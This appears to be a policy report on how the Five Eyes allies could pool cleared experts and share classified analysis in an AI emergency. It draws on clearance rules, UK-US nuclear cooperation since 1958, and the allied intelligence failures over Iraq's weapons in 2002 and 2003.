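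The partnership also has experts in The Technical Cooperation Program, which links the five countries' defence scientists and is now called Five Eyes Science and Technology. It grew out of a British-American agreement of 1957. Canada joined that year, Australia in 1965 and New Zealand in 1969, according to *The Military Medicine Panel (TP 22)* by Reade, the chair of one of the programme's panels. Dstl, the British defence laboratory, says in *Five Eyes science and technology* that more than 2,000 scientists take part in hundreds of activities, including testing, prototyping and experiments. Unlike UKUSA, which covers interception, the programme covers research, so it would be a natural place to test an AI model.

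Reade's panel shows how the programme can work. In 2012 Australian researchers began studying frozen platelets, which could stop wounded soldiers bleeding to death where fresh ones are unavailable. They published a successful pilot trial in 2019 and gave their protocol to colleagues in New Zealand and the United States. By 2026 all three countries had finished enrolling patients in large trials with matching designs. Separate teams were running comparable experiments, which the civilian institutes were trying to learn to do through their joint tests. The work took fourteen years, partly because clinical trials are inherently slow. AI tests are not, but the panel hears proposals only twice a year and cannot pay for projects, staff or travel.

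The programme's leadership does not meet often either. Dstl describes the meeting it hosted in September 2025, with nearly 40 delegates, as the year's only chance for all the national principals, their deputies and the heads of the science groups to meet. A panel on AI might move faster than one on medicine, but nothing in these accounts resembles a duty roster. In an emergency, the programme would be most useful for finding defence scientists who already have agreed terms for protecting each other's intellectual property, and many of whom presumably hold clearances.

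Three of the Five Eyes countries have gone further on AI. DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced an agreement with the British and Canadian defence ministries for joint research and testing in AI, cyber security and resilient systems. Australia and New Zealand are not parties to the agreement. One project already under way, CASTLE, trains AI to defend computer networks.

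### Clearances and passports

A government that wanted a developer's engineers to help with a classified question would have to clear them first. The most recent American averages for all cases come from the vetting agency, as reported by the recruitment site ClearanceJobs. Official figures in the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* show shorter times, partly because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. British ministers do not publish current times. In *Defence*, Jarvis (2026), the minister responsible, told Parliament only that the vetting service was meeting its targets. The table therefore gives the targets from *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*, which the NAO, Britain's public spending watchdog, published in 2023. The Australian vetting agency, AGSVA (2026), publishes its times.

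| Clearance | Time | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Secret | 92 days | Average, fastest 90% of cases | Performance Accountability Council |
| US Top Secret | 205 days | Average, fastest 90% of cases | Performance Accountability Council |
| US Top Secret | 243 days | Average, all cases | ClearanceJobs |
| UK Security Check (for Secret) | 25 days | Target for 85% of cases, as of 2023 | NAO |
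| UK Developed Vetting (for Top Secret) | 95 days | Target for 85% of cases, as of 2023 | NAO |
| Australian Negative Vetting 1 (for Secret) | 70 days | Twelve months to November 2026 | AGSVA |

The British vetting service has not always met its targets. In April 2022 it completed only 7% of its Developed Vetting cases on time, though ministers report that it has since recovered. In the United States, investigators have become much quicker, and the longest stage is now the decision on the completed file. Of the 243 days for Top Secret clearance, the investigation takes 97 and the decision 126. When the NAO investigated, British departments could ask for faster treatment of up to 3% of their requests.

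Australia can recognise a visitor's foreign clearance for up to 12 months if the visitor's country has a security-of-information agreement with Australia, according to AGSVA's *Security Clearances for Non-Australian Citizens* (2024). A cleared American specialist could fly to Canberra and start work without new vetting. But the visitor must come on defence business, and only sponsors in the Defence Department or on its contracts can request recognition. Australia's civilian AI institute would therefore need a Defence sponsor to make the request.

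Nationality is a bigger obstacle than time. With limited exceptions, the United States grants clearances only to its own citizens. Permanent residents cannot see NOFORN material even though American law treats them as US persons, according to the DoD's *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals (NOFORN)*. Australia also normally requires citizenship. AGSVA's *Sponsoring a Non-Australian Citizen's Security Clearance* (2025) explains that a sponsoring department may waive this requirement, but that the vetting agency can still refuse the clearance. British vetting puts more weight on how long someone has lived in the UK, though GCHQ recruits only British citizens.

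These rules fit badly with a field that recruits worldwide. Suppose the six engineers who best understand the escaped model are in California, and that two are American citizens, one is British, one Canadian, one Indian and one Chinese. The two Americans could get clearances in seven or eight months. It may take longer if either was born abroad and has family there, since vetting time generally grows with the complexity of a person's background. The Briton and the Canadian come from partner countries, but that does not help them much. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted that under the directive on foreign disclosure, American intelligence can go to governments and international bodies but not to individual foreign nationals. Their own governments would have to clear them and take them on. The Indian and Chinese engineers have no realistic route to clearance. The partnership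 would lose four of the six, or would have to question them without explaining why.

Asking without explaining can work for narrow questions, such as whether the model can run on a particular chip. It fails when the engineer needs to see the evidence to realise what matters in it. A better remedy is for governments to clear a few eligible people at each developer in advance and keep them briefed. The industrial annex to the British-American agreement of 1961 already lets Britain send classified material directly to an American-owned firm in the UK, if the firm has a reciprocal clearance and the material is releasable. Google DeepMind in London is American-owned. The annex excludes firms controlled by a third country unless the government releasing the material makes an exception, which would be a problem for a developer with a large foreign investor.

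### The warning of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber centres, the NSA's cyber security directorate, and CISA issued a joint warning about frontier AI. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*, they predict that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote.

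The agency heads kept their advice to company boards and executives basic. They said organisations should expose fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, replace or isolate systems that no longer get security updates, tighten access controls, and rehearse their response to a breach. Organisations should also use AI in their own defence. The signatories acknowledged that none of the practical steps was new, but argued that they had become urgent because the time between the discovery of a weakness and its exploitation was shrinking.

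This was a good public warning. Anyone in Tokyo or Nairobi could read it, no originator had to approve its further release, and a hospital that followed the advice would be harder for the escaped model to break into. It also shows that the five governments' agencies can agree on a plain text about AI and publish it under their leaders' names. It is much less useful as evidence of joint analysis. The agency heads named no model and cited no test, so an outside expert cannot check the forecast of "months" or tell how sure the agencies were.

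No AI institute signed the warning. That hardly matters for the advice on patching, but it does matter for the forecast of what the next models will be able to do, because the institutes specialize in that question. They may have contributed privately. If they did not, the cyber agencies were making a claim about AI capability without the civilian teams who test for it. The six agencies also share sources, so they can make the same mistakes, as allied services did about Iraq's weapons in 2002 and 2003.

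Cybersecurity Dive pointed out in its report on the warning that the Trump administration had recently barred Anthropic from offering its most advanced models to foreign users. American officials were therefore urging allied companies to defend themselves with AI while their own government was restricting the allies' access to some of the best models.

### What the ministers agreed in August, and what they only discussed

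Access came up again two months later, when the five countries' home affairs, interior and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026 for the annual Five Country Ministerial. These ministers deal mainly with borders, policing and counterterrorism, while most of the signals agencies answer to defence or foreign ministers. Their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), has a short section on AI in which the choice of verbs matters a good deal.

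The ministers committed to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models" in support of secure innovation and cyber security. This is the firmest promise in the section and addresses the first thing emergency analysts need, but it is vague. The ministers did not specify who would get access, to which models, how quickly, or what would happen if a developer or the American government refused. The wording covers access for a bank that wants to find flaws in its own software as well as the very different case of analysts who need an unreleased model immediately.

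The ministers discussed which characteristics of a model might require additional government scrutiny. An agreed list would be valuable because all five governments could use it to see at the same time that a model needed more scrutiny, much as the criteria of Gomez and colleagues are meant to work for incidents. The ministers announced no list or threshold, and no plan to draw one up.

The ministers made more definite commitments elsewhere in the communiqué. On terrorism, they agreed to actions that include "joint assessment on emerging threats". For major events such as the Olympic Games, they promised to work more closely on threat assessment beforehand. The AI section does not promise joint assessment, which is the closest term in the communiqué to emergency analysis. It opens by describing the danger as AI in the hands of malicious actors. A model that escapes without anyone intending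 it fits that description poorly, though the later reference to AI-related national security risks is broad enough to include it.

Australia's home affairs minister, who chaired the meeting, told reporters afterwards that there had been "extensive conversations" about AI, but that he would always be limited in what he could disclose about them (Burke, 2026, *Transcript*). His examples were mostly of governments using AI against terrorism, drug smuggling and scams. He also said that the time between the discovery of a software weakness and its exploitation had fallen from two and a half years to about 10 hours. He gave no source for either figure, but if the 10-hour figure is roughly right, an agency that waits overnight for an originator's consent to share a finding may be able to share it only after the attack.

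The ministers also shared lessons from their countries' tabletop exercises on AI, in which officials talk through an invented crisis and decide what they would do. The communiqué calls these exercises national, so each government appears to have run its own. The ministers published no dates, scenarios, participants or results, and did not say which lessons they shared. The exchange is still encouraging, because governments that have practised separately and compared notes will know something about each other's legal powers and who would be in charge.

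But national exercises do not test the hardest part of an allied response. The Australian government can rehearse by itself how it would order a data centre to shut down, but it would need the American originator, the disclosure official and the Australian analyst in the same exercise to find out how long a NOFORN finding takes to reach Canberra. Preferably, the exercise would also include someone from the developer who has no security clearance.

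## British and American nuclear weapons scientists since 1958

Britain and the United States share nuclear weapons secrets under a much closer arrangement than the general Five Eyes rules. Since 1958, scientists from their weapons laboratories have met in standing groups, visited each other's sites and compared weapon designs. This is the strongest precedent for pooling AI experts under shared secrecy, because nuclear weapons work also depends on a very small number of qualified people who can do little without access to secrets.

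### The wartime partnership and the 1946 cut-off

The collaboration began during the Second World War. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Roosevelt and Churchill reasoned that they would get an atomic bomb sooner by pooling "all available British and American brains and resources". Britain sent a mission to Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. *A partnership between countries that endures today* (Piccolo, 2022) counts only 19 members, but several led research groups and others helped to design the bomb's explosives and predict its blast. The mission included refugees from Austria, Germany and Poland. Today's clearance rules would make such a mixed team hard to assemble. One member, Klaus Fuchs, passed nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union.

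Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides ended it. In November 1945 their successors, Truman and Attlee, and Canada's prime minister called for "full and effective cooperation", but they soon disagreed about what this meant. According to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Attlee wanted help with a British plutonium programme, while Truman insisted that the phrase covered only basic science.

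The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* settled the argument against Britain by postponing the exchange of industrial know-how until there were enforceable safeguards against destructive use. The leaders' promise of November 1945 had lasted less than a year because nothing in American law backed it. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes the Act as the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. British scientists lost access even to reports they had written, and the last of them left Los Alamos in April 1947, according to Piccolo. In 1948 the American, British and Canadian governments agreed to keep exchanging information in nine areas, but Arneson wrote that the Act led Washington to share less than London wanted.

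### What the 1958 agreement permits

Britain then built its own bombs. In 1958 Congress relaxed the law to allow exchanges of weapons data, but only with nations that had themselves made substantial progress in the field (Lowry 2018). Britain was the only American ally that qualified. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July, and it took effect on 4 August.

*Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958), the agreement's text as published by the UK Government, contains two main rules on information. The British and American governments decide jointly what they need to exchange for defence planning, training, assessing enemies' capabilities, delivery systems and military reactors. For weapon design, the government that holds the information decides, after consulting the other, whether the recipient needs it to improve its own weapons.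 Neither may hand over a complete weapon. Each can specify which categories of people may see the information it shares, and neither may pass the other's secrets to a third country without permission.

The nuclear agreement gives the partners legal permission to share but leaves much to their judgement. Unlike the signals intelligence agreement, it contains no presumption that they share everything.

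On 25 August 1958, three weeks after the agreement took effect, British and American weapons scientists began a three-day meeting in Washington. The Americans described the size, yield, electrical design and safety devices of nine weapons that they were producing or soon would be, and the British gave matching details of their own. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Quarterly Progress Report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1958) described the British programme as advanced and said some of its ideas were expected to benefit the United States. The Americans also noticed, almost as soon as they saw the British work, that the British had apparently made no major effort to ensure that an accidental detonation at one point in a weapon's explosive could not set off a nuclear blast. Spotting such gaps in another team's work is the main thing an ally could contribute to emergency analysis.

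The agreement as a whole has no expiry date. Under the 1958 text, either government could end the exchange of information, but only with a year's notice and at fixed points, after ten years and then every five. A later article on transfers of materials, equipment and non-nuclear parts had an expiry date, so the governments had to keep renewing it, most recently every ten years. An amendment signed on 25 July 2024 deletes the words "prior to December 31, 2024" from that article, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024). The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* says this makes the whole agreement enduring. Secrets already exchanged would stay protected even if the agreement ended.

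A permanent arrangement is more dependable in an emergency, but it removes the opportunity for scrutiny at renewal. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2024), members of the House of Lords complained that Parliament had never debated the amendments of 1994, 2004 and 2014, and asked the government to report on the agreement every ten years. A defence official had described many of the changes as housekeeping, but withdrew the word when a committee pressed him about the loss of renewals.

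### Working groups and visits

The laboratories do most of their joint work in standing Joint Working Groups. In January 2002 there were 16, according to a minister's answer to Parliament recorded in Hansard's *Joint Working Groups*. Their subjects included warhead physics, materials, computing, nuclear counter-terrorism and the response to warhead accidents. In October 2000, scientists from the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, came to Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) for a meeting of the warhead physics group.

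British governments long refused to give details of visits under the agreement (Hansard, 1990), so the following figures are unusually informative, though they are 25 years old. The numbers of American visitors come from Hansard (2002).

| Year | Working-group meetings in the UK | Working-group meetings in the US | American visits to AWE | Americans who visited AWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 78 | 123 | 100 | 365 |
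| 2000 | 66 | 116 | 98 | 384 |
| 2001 | 61 | 120 | 87 | 296 |

That is about one meeting a month for each of the 16 groups. People who meet that often know who is good at what, which results to distrust and whom to call. They also don't need to renegotiate the rules each time.

The visitors to AWE came from nearly 40 organisations, including the CIA, Lockheed Martin and several small consultancies. Americans need a security approval called a VISAM for such visits. Under the agreement, each government may also limit access to particular material, so a scientist with permission to enter the site may not be allowed into every room.

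In evidence published as the International Agreements Committee's *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024), the same defence official said that relatively few people are qualified to do this research. He thought the greatest benefit came from having two distinct scientific communities that could take a fresh look at each other's problems. He was defending his own programme, but the Washington meeting of 1958 supports his view.

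### Rehearsing for an accident

According to Ministry of Defence guidance for the emergency services, the ministry would lead a joint response with the United States if an American nuclear weapon were involved in an accident in Britain. The two countries have practised this several times. Hansard (2000) lists exercises in Suffolk in 1994 and Somerset in 1998, and the Ministry of Defence's *Exercise DIAMOND DRAGON 15 Lessons Identified Report* (2016) gives a fairly frank account of another in 2015.

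In that exercise, an American transport aircraft carrying two nuclear weapons crashed at an airfield in Suffolk. Fire damaged one weapon and released radioactive material. Some of the technical work went very well. British and American models of the radioactive plume matched regardless of who took the readings or which system processed them. Responders sent secure data from the site to specialists at Sandia, and AWE sent data to the Energy Department's headquarters.

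The exercise had other problems that an AI emergency team could easily repeat. AWE's team and the American accident specialists had not trained together before, so they had a "very steep learning curve". They had not agreed what level of classified information they could discuss. The Americans wanted to keep the exercise unclassified, which the report calls almost impossible in such a scenario and a possible cause of mistrust. All the American visitors had security approvals, but they could not get into the area where AWE was processing classified material. The two countries also used different templates for planning the recovery of a weapon. When a British computer system failed in the heat, the only laptop left did not have the right templates.

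By the time of the 2015 exercise, the agreement was 57 years old, and a working group on warhead accidents had existed since at least 2002. Regular contact between scientists evidently does not prepare a response team unless the team itself rehearses. In April 2024, the Ministry of Defence (2024) still cited the 2015 exercise as the most recent of its kind, though the two countries had practised other nuclear tasks together since then.

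The Nuclear Forensics User Group is a closer parallel to emergency analysis. In it, British and American scientists work out where seized nuclear material, or an unexplained nuclear event, came from. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2025), which runs the American weapons laboratories, says the group started with scientific exchanges and comparisons of technical methods. It now runs exercises, reviews its members' work and involves intelligence and law enforcement agencies. It aims to shorten the time between an event and a shared conclusion that both countries' leaders can use, though the agency gives no figure for how long this takes. The AI institute network has not yet made the same move from comparing methods to preparing for real events.

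### What each side brought, and who was left out

The legal permission and the meetings would have achieved much less if Britain had had nothing to offer, and how much it did offer is disputed. *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, argues that Britain won its place partly by exaggerating its success with hydrogen bombs, and that from 1958 the United States supplied detailed designs for Britain to manufacture as its own. The American assessment of August 1958 suggests that British scientists by then had real knowledge to trade. But if British weapons did rely that heavily on American designs, agreement between the two laboratories became weaker evidence that both were right. The defence official conceded in 2024 that Britain gets more out of the agreement than the United States does, but insisted that the British deterrent remains independent.

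The arrangement is also limited to two countries. Canada took part in the wartime project and the 1948 exchange, but neither it nor New Zealand is a party to the 1958 agreement. Australia is to receive submarine reactors as sealed units under the separate AUKUS pact, which covers propulsion and not weapons. The official told the committee that the United States has no comparable agreement with any other country, and that its nuclear dialogue with France is less deep. Most NATO members are outside the arrangement. If British and American scientists combined their secrets to trace a smuggled bomb component found in Norway, they might need permission from both governments before telling the Norwegians how they had traced it.

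### Could AI specialists work the same way?

The biggest difference between the nuclear case and AI is ownership. The 1946 Act made a government commission the owner of all fissionable material in the United States and of every plant that could make enough for a bomb. The nuclear secrets that the two governments later exchanged were mostly about things they controlled. Companies own the frontier AI models, so a British-American working group on AI could examine only what a developer agreed to provide or a government had the power to demand.

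Private employment need not be a major obstacle. A private contractor, Triad National Security, operates Los Alamos for the government, and contractors' staff were among the visitors to AWE. Engineers from AI developers could join a cleared group on similar terms, at least if they had the right nationality. The nuclear laboratories have also practised "managed access", in which inspectors check a sensitive site without learning its secrets. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) lists joint exercises of this kind, including visits to warhead plants in both countries. A developer might accept a similar arrangement, in which cleared analysts test a model on the company's own computers and never hold its weights.

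A second difference is that much AI expertise is not secret. Few physicists outside the weapons laboratories could say much about a warhead, but a university researcher or an engineer at a small company might well recognise strange behaviour in a model. A closed group would miss such people, and its members' knowledge would also age quickly. Warheads stay in service for decades, whereas a specialist who has not used the latest AI models may be out of date within a year.

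These are good reasons not to copy the whole nuclear system, but they don't rule out copying the working groups. Britain and the United States could set up a few small groups of cleared specialists, for example on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Members could come from UK AISI, CAISI, the signals agencies and the developers. The groups would meet monthly, test new models together, and agree in advance what they could tell each other and what they could pass on to Japan or the EU. Los Alamos has already adapted the format to include university faculty, through academic working groups that the Texas A&M University System likens to the laboratories' joint groups.

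Sharing AI analysis might be legally easier than sharing nuclear data. The nuclear scientists needed a special agreement because a statute forbade them to share, and American law still bars exchanges of restricted nuclear data except where it specifically authorises them. No comparable statute covers AI as a whole, and general agreements on protecting secrets already exist, so the harder task would be getting developers' consent and protection against sudden export restrictions like those of June 2026.

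The 1958 agreement itself may be enough for an AI emergency in which a model produces what looks like a workable nuclear weapon design. Scientists at Los Alamos and AWE would be the right people to judge the design. They could probably compare their conclusions under the existing rules, since the 2024 amendment confirms that the agreement's purposes include support for reducing nuclear threats. They would still need the developer's logs to find out who had received the design.

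## Allied intelligence on Iraq's weapons, 2002 to 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American, British and Australian intelligence agencies shared most of their evidence on Iraq's weapons, and all overestimated what Iraq had, though to different degrees. Official inquiries later published unusually full accounts of how the agencies reached their judgements. These accounts help to show whether a small, close group of allies judges well, since Five Eyes would pool AI experts under similar secrecy. The Iraq analysts had months to find their mistakes, far longer than an AI emergency would allow.

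### What the agencies judged and what investigators found

In October 2002 the American agencies set out their joint view of Iraq's weapons in a National Intelligence Estimate. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, more than 1,000 people from the United States, Britain and Australia, searched for the weapons. The table compares the estimate with the group's findings. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, summarises both.

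| Subject | American estimate, October 2002 | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq had restarted its programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade (moderate confidence) | No attempt to rebuild the programme after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons, and mobile plants for making more (high confidence) | Iraq had destroyed its weapons stocks in 1991 and 1992; no evidence of mobile plants |
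| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 tonnes (high confidence in the weapons, little specific information on the stockpile) | Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; no credible sign of new production |
| Missiles | Iraq had missiles that exceeded UN range limits | Correct |

The commission told President Bush that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments", according to the Arms Control Association.

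The British government published a dossier in September 2002 with similar conclusions and a prominent claim that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes. Lord Butler, who reviewed the British intelligence in 2004, thought the dossier should have left this claim out. He also found that its language may have suggested "fuller and firmer intelligence" than the government had (RFE/RL, 2004). By then, British intelligence had withdrawn unreliable reports from human sources that Iraq had recently produced biological agents, according to *Iraq Intelligence 'Seriously Flawed'* (Cordon, 2004).

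Australia's two assessment agencies drew different conclusions from the same material. In early 2003 the Office of National Assessments (ONA), which reports to the prime minister, judged that Iraq must have the weapons, while the Defence Intelligence Organisation (DIO) still considered the evidence inconclusive. Flood (2004), in *Report of the Inquiry into Australian Intelligence Agencies*, found both agencies more cautious than their American and British partners and closer to the truth. But he called the intelligence "thin, ambiguous and incomplete", and noted that Australian analysts found foreign reports harder to challenge. They had little else to work with, since partner agencies supplied 97% of the new material as the flow of reports rose tenfold from September 2002, according to the Australian Parliament's *The Accuracy of the Assessments*. The Australian agencies had marked only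 22% of the new material as tested.

### How Curveball's story spread

The American judgement on Iraq's biological weapons rested almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, handled him and passed what he said to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA distributed almost 100 reports from him. He claimed that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants and that he had been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers.

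Germany's BND would not let the Americans question Curveball, the Iraqi source who described mobile biological weapons plants, and told them he refused to speak to Americans. The DIA's collectors saw themselves as a "conduit" and left it to the analysts who read the reports to decide whether he was truthful. The analysts could check whether such plants were technically possible and whether his story fitted what else they knew, but they could not find out whether he had ever worked on a weapons programme.

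The analysts' wording still became more certain. In December 2000 they wrote that a single credible source suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but they could not confirm this. By October 2001 they judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three such agents, and a year later the estimate stated that Iraq "has" biological weapons. The estimate cited several sources for the mobile plants, but apart from Curveball there were only three, with one report each. One was an asylum seeker who recanted in October 2003. Another came through an Iraqi exile group. The DIA warned colleagues in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but never recalled his report, so analysts began using it again two months later.

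These men were weak sources, but there is no evidence that they copied Curveball, and the CIA later found no link between him and the exile group. Other supposed confirmation did depend on him. In December 2002 a CIA official summarised the reasons for believing Curveball in a memorandum. One was that several allied services had judged the core of the reporting reliable at a meeting in 2001. But they had judged Curveball's own reports, so their agreement was not separate evidence. One service had recently reaffirmed its view but declined to give details of any sources who might corroborate him. Another reason was that American contractors had reproduced the design he described and it worked. This showed that such a plant could exist, but not that Iraq had one.

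The error also spread to other subjects. The Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst told the commission that much of the agencies' confidence about chemical weapons "was built on" their confidence about biological ones. Something similar could easily happen with an AI model. If one team reports that an escaped model can copy itself, another may read ambiguous network traffic as copying, and a minister may then treat the two reports as independent findings.

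### What secrecy kept people from checking

There were warnings about Curveball's reliability. In May 2000 an American official met him once, for a medical test. The BND had told the Americans that he spoke no English, but the official found his English excellent and noticed that he had a hangover. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route the mobile plants supposedly took. Analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary structure to deceive them. In April 2002 an allied service told the CIA that some of Curveball's behaviour was "typical of individuals we would normally assess as fabricators", but it continued to support his reporting officially.

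The CIA asked again for access to Curveball that autumn. Over lunch, a German representative told the CIA division chief responsible for relations with the BND that Curveball was "crazy" and might be inventing his story, but that Germany would deny this if anyone asked. The division chief passed the warning on without much urgency because he assumed the agencies had other evidence and did not know how much depended on Curveball.

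On 20 December 2002 the BND again refused the United States access to Curveball but allowed it to use his information publicly, provided it protected him as a source. Under originator control, Washington could publish the claim while the BND withheld the material needed to test it. A month later the CIA asked for the interview transcripts. The BND refused to supply them or to vouch for the information, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents. On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the mobile plants to the UN Security Council as fact.

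Nobody had told Powell of the doubts, although he had spent days removing weak claims from his speech. It is unclear where the warnings stopped. The division chief said he had warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin. McLaughlin denied it, writing that no one had come forward to say Curveball was a fabricator. The speech also used the exile group's source. A DIA official who knew about the warning against him attended the meetings that checked the text, but did not realise that the passage came from him. Reports that hide a source's identity protect the source, but also make it harder for colleagues to recognise a known liar.

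The BND finally let the CIA question Curveball in mid-March 2004, according to a declassified document from the National Archives. The questioning took three days, and he could not explain the wall. Travel records had already shown that he was out of Iraq when the accident he described supposedly took place. Kundnani (2011) argues that earlier access might have made the war slightly less likely. This is plausible, but in 2004 the interviewers had evidence collected in Iraq after the invasion, and in 2002 they would have had little more than the satellite images.

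Despite the secrecy, the analysts could have written that no American had properly questioned their main source, Curveball, but they did not. The WMD Commission mainly blamed a prior belief that Iraq was hiding weapons, which had become so strong that analysts treated missing evidence as proof of concealment. It found no political pressure on their judgements. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the commission's own report described how two CIA analysts lost their posts after questioning Curveball's reliability. The report's account of the German side is also thin because the commission interviewed neither Curveball nor the officials who handled him, as the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* pointed out.

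Similar barriers existed within and between the Five Eyes governments. Specialists in Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff objected in writing to parts of the September dossier, one of them because he knew of no solid evidence that Iraq was producing chemical weapons. They were told that new intelligence had arrived but was too sensitive for them to see, so the people best qualified to judge the claim had to accept it on trust. In Australia, the agencies told Parliament that they received the full classified American estimate only on 22 January 2003, almost four months after it was completed. The version published in October 2002 left out the dissent of the State Department's intelligence bureau, which thought the claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

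### Inspectors outside the alliance

UN weapons inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. The UN's inspection commission had about 250 staff there from 60 countries, roughly half of them inspectors. In four months the inspectors made 731 unannounced inspections of 411 sites. After Powell's speech they looked for the mobile plants and found food-testing laboratories, workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment. Their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that they had found no evidence of banned activity.

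In 2002 an allied service reported that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium, and that October an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents that appeared to support the report. State Department analysts soon doubted that the documents were genuine, but the CIA went months without examining them properly, and Bush referred to Iraqi attempts to buy African uranium in his State of the Union speech in January 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which handled the nuclear inspections, recognised the documents as forgeries as soon as it reviewed them. Signatures and official titles were wrong, and one document dated a meeting to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that day was a Friday.

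For this, the IAEA needed only the documents and people willing to read them critically, not a secret source. But it could not start until the United States handed over the documents. An AI institute outside Five Eyes would likewise need someone to hand over a developer's logs before it could start analyzing them.

Inspectors could not prove that Iraq had no weapons. Iraq had obstructed them for years and could not account for all its old stocks. Blix, who led the inspection commission UNMOVIC, also reported those gaps, but warned that nobody should conclude from them that the weapons existed. On 11 March ONA wrote that Iraq claimed to have nothing to declare and that "US and UNMOVIC assessments say the opposite". This badly misrepresented what the inspectors had reported four days earlier. Their independent evidence was of little use to the government because its analysts read it as support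 for what they already believed.

### Why Canadian analysts did better

Canada belonged to the same partnership and saw much of the same intelligence, but its main assessment body, a small secretariat in the Privy Council Office, was not convinced. Alan Barnes, who directed its Middle East and Africa division, describes its work in the NATO Association of Canada's *An Intelligence Success*. In late August 2002 Canadian analysts wrote a joint paper on Iraq's weapons in five days. They concluded that Iraq could have only very small quantities of chemical agents left from before 1991, and that these would probably no longer work. They saw no convincing signs of new chemical production or of a revived nuclear programme. They were less sure about biological weapons, which are easier to hide.

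The Canadian analysts' reasoning on nuclear weapons is a good example of how to use missing evidence. A real programme would have needed far more equipment and raw material than the scattered purchases the Americans cited, and Iraq would have struggled to hide it all. American analysts assumed that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his arsenal as fast as he could, so they attributed the missing evidence to concealment. The Canadians thought he might have suspended the work, so they could consider that there might be nothing to find.

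Barnes considers the lack of political pressure the most important difference. The Canadian government was not using intelligence to win public support for a war. Some Canadian officials did press the secretariat to move closer to the American view because they feared damaging relations with Washington. After Canada declined to join the invasion, the United States shared less intelligence on Iraq with it for several months.

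Personal contact with allies also helped. According to a Canadian Press report carried by CKOM, Barnes found that allied analysts often admitted doubts in private conversation. Their agencies' classified papers were firmer, and their governments' public statements included no caveats. A Canadian who knew the analysts therefore had better information than a minister who read the dossier. Hearing such doubts is one of the advantages of a close alliance, and a formal exchange of finished reports would not have conveyed them.

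Expertise probably mattered too. In March 2003, analysts in Canada's defence department predicted that searchers were unlikely to find such weapons. These analysts had taken part in earlier UN inspections. In Australia, several of the DIO's six to ten weapons analysts had also taken part, and all had some technical background. The less accurate ONA had one or two weapons analysts, with no specific technical training. Two cases are too few to separate expertise from other causes, but they suggest that analysts who had handled the evidence themselves were harder to mislead.

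Barnes has a stake in this account because he was lead drafter of 21 of the secretariat's assessments on Iraq and supervised 20 more, and much of the record is still secret. Starting from scepticism also happened to suit this case. But in 1990 American analysts underestimated Iraq, expecting it to need most of the decade to build a nuclear weapon, and they discovered after the Gulf War that it had been much closer. The Canadian record is good evidence that allies can share intelligence and still reach different conclusions, but it doesn't show that the more sceptical ally is usually right.

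The alliance also gained little from Canada's better judgement. The secretariat marked its Iraq assessments "Canadian Eyes Only" to avoid an awkward disagreement with the Americans. Meanwhile, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service sent Washington a report saying that Saddam seemed eager to acquire nuclear weapons quickly. The service withdrew the report after the secretariat objected, but by then the Americans had the impression that Canada agreed with them.

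### How much agreement is worth

When five governments agree, the value of their agreement depends on how likely they are to make the same mistake. Suppose that n teams each estimate how many hours an escaped model would need to break into a hospital network. Each team's error has variance s², a measure of how widely its errors spread. Any two teams' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The sum of the errors then contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Averaging divides the sum by n, and so divides its variance by n²:

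variance of the average error = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The correlations in the following table are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for intelligence agencies or AI institutes.

| Teams (n) | Correlation (r) | Variance left, compared with one team |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 82% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 37% |

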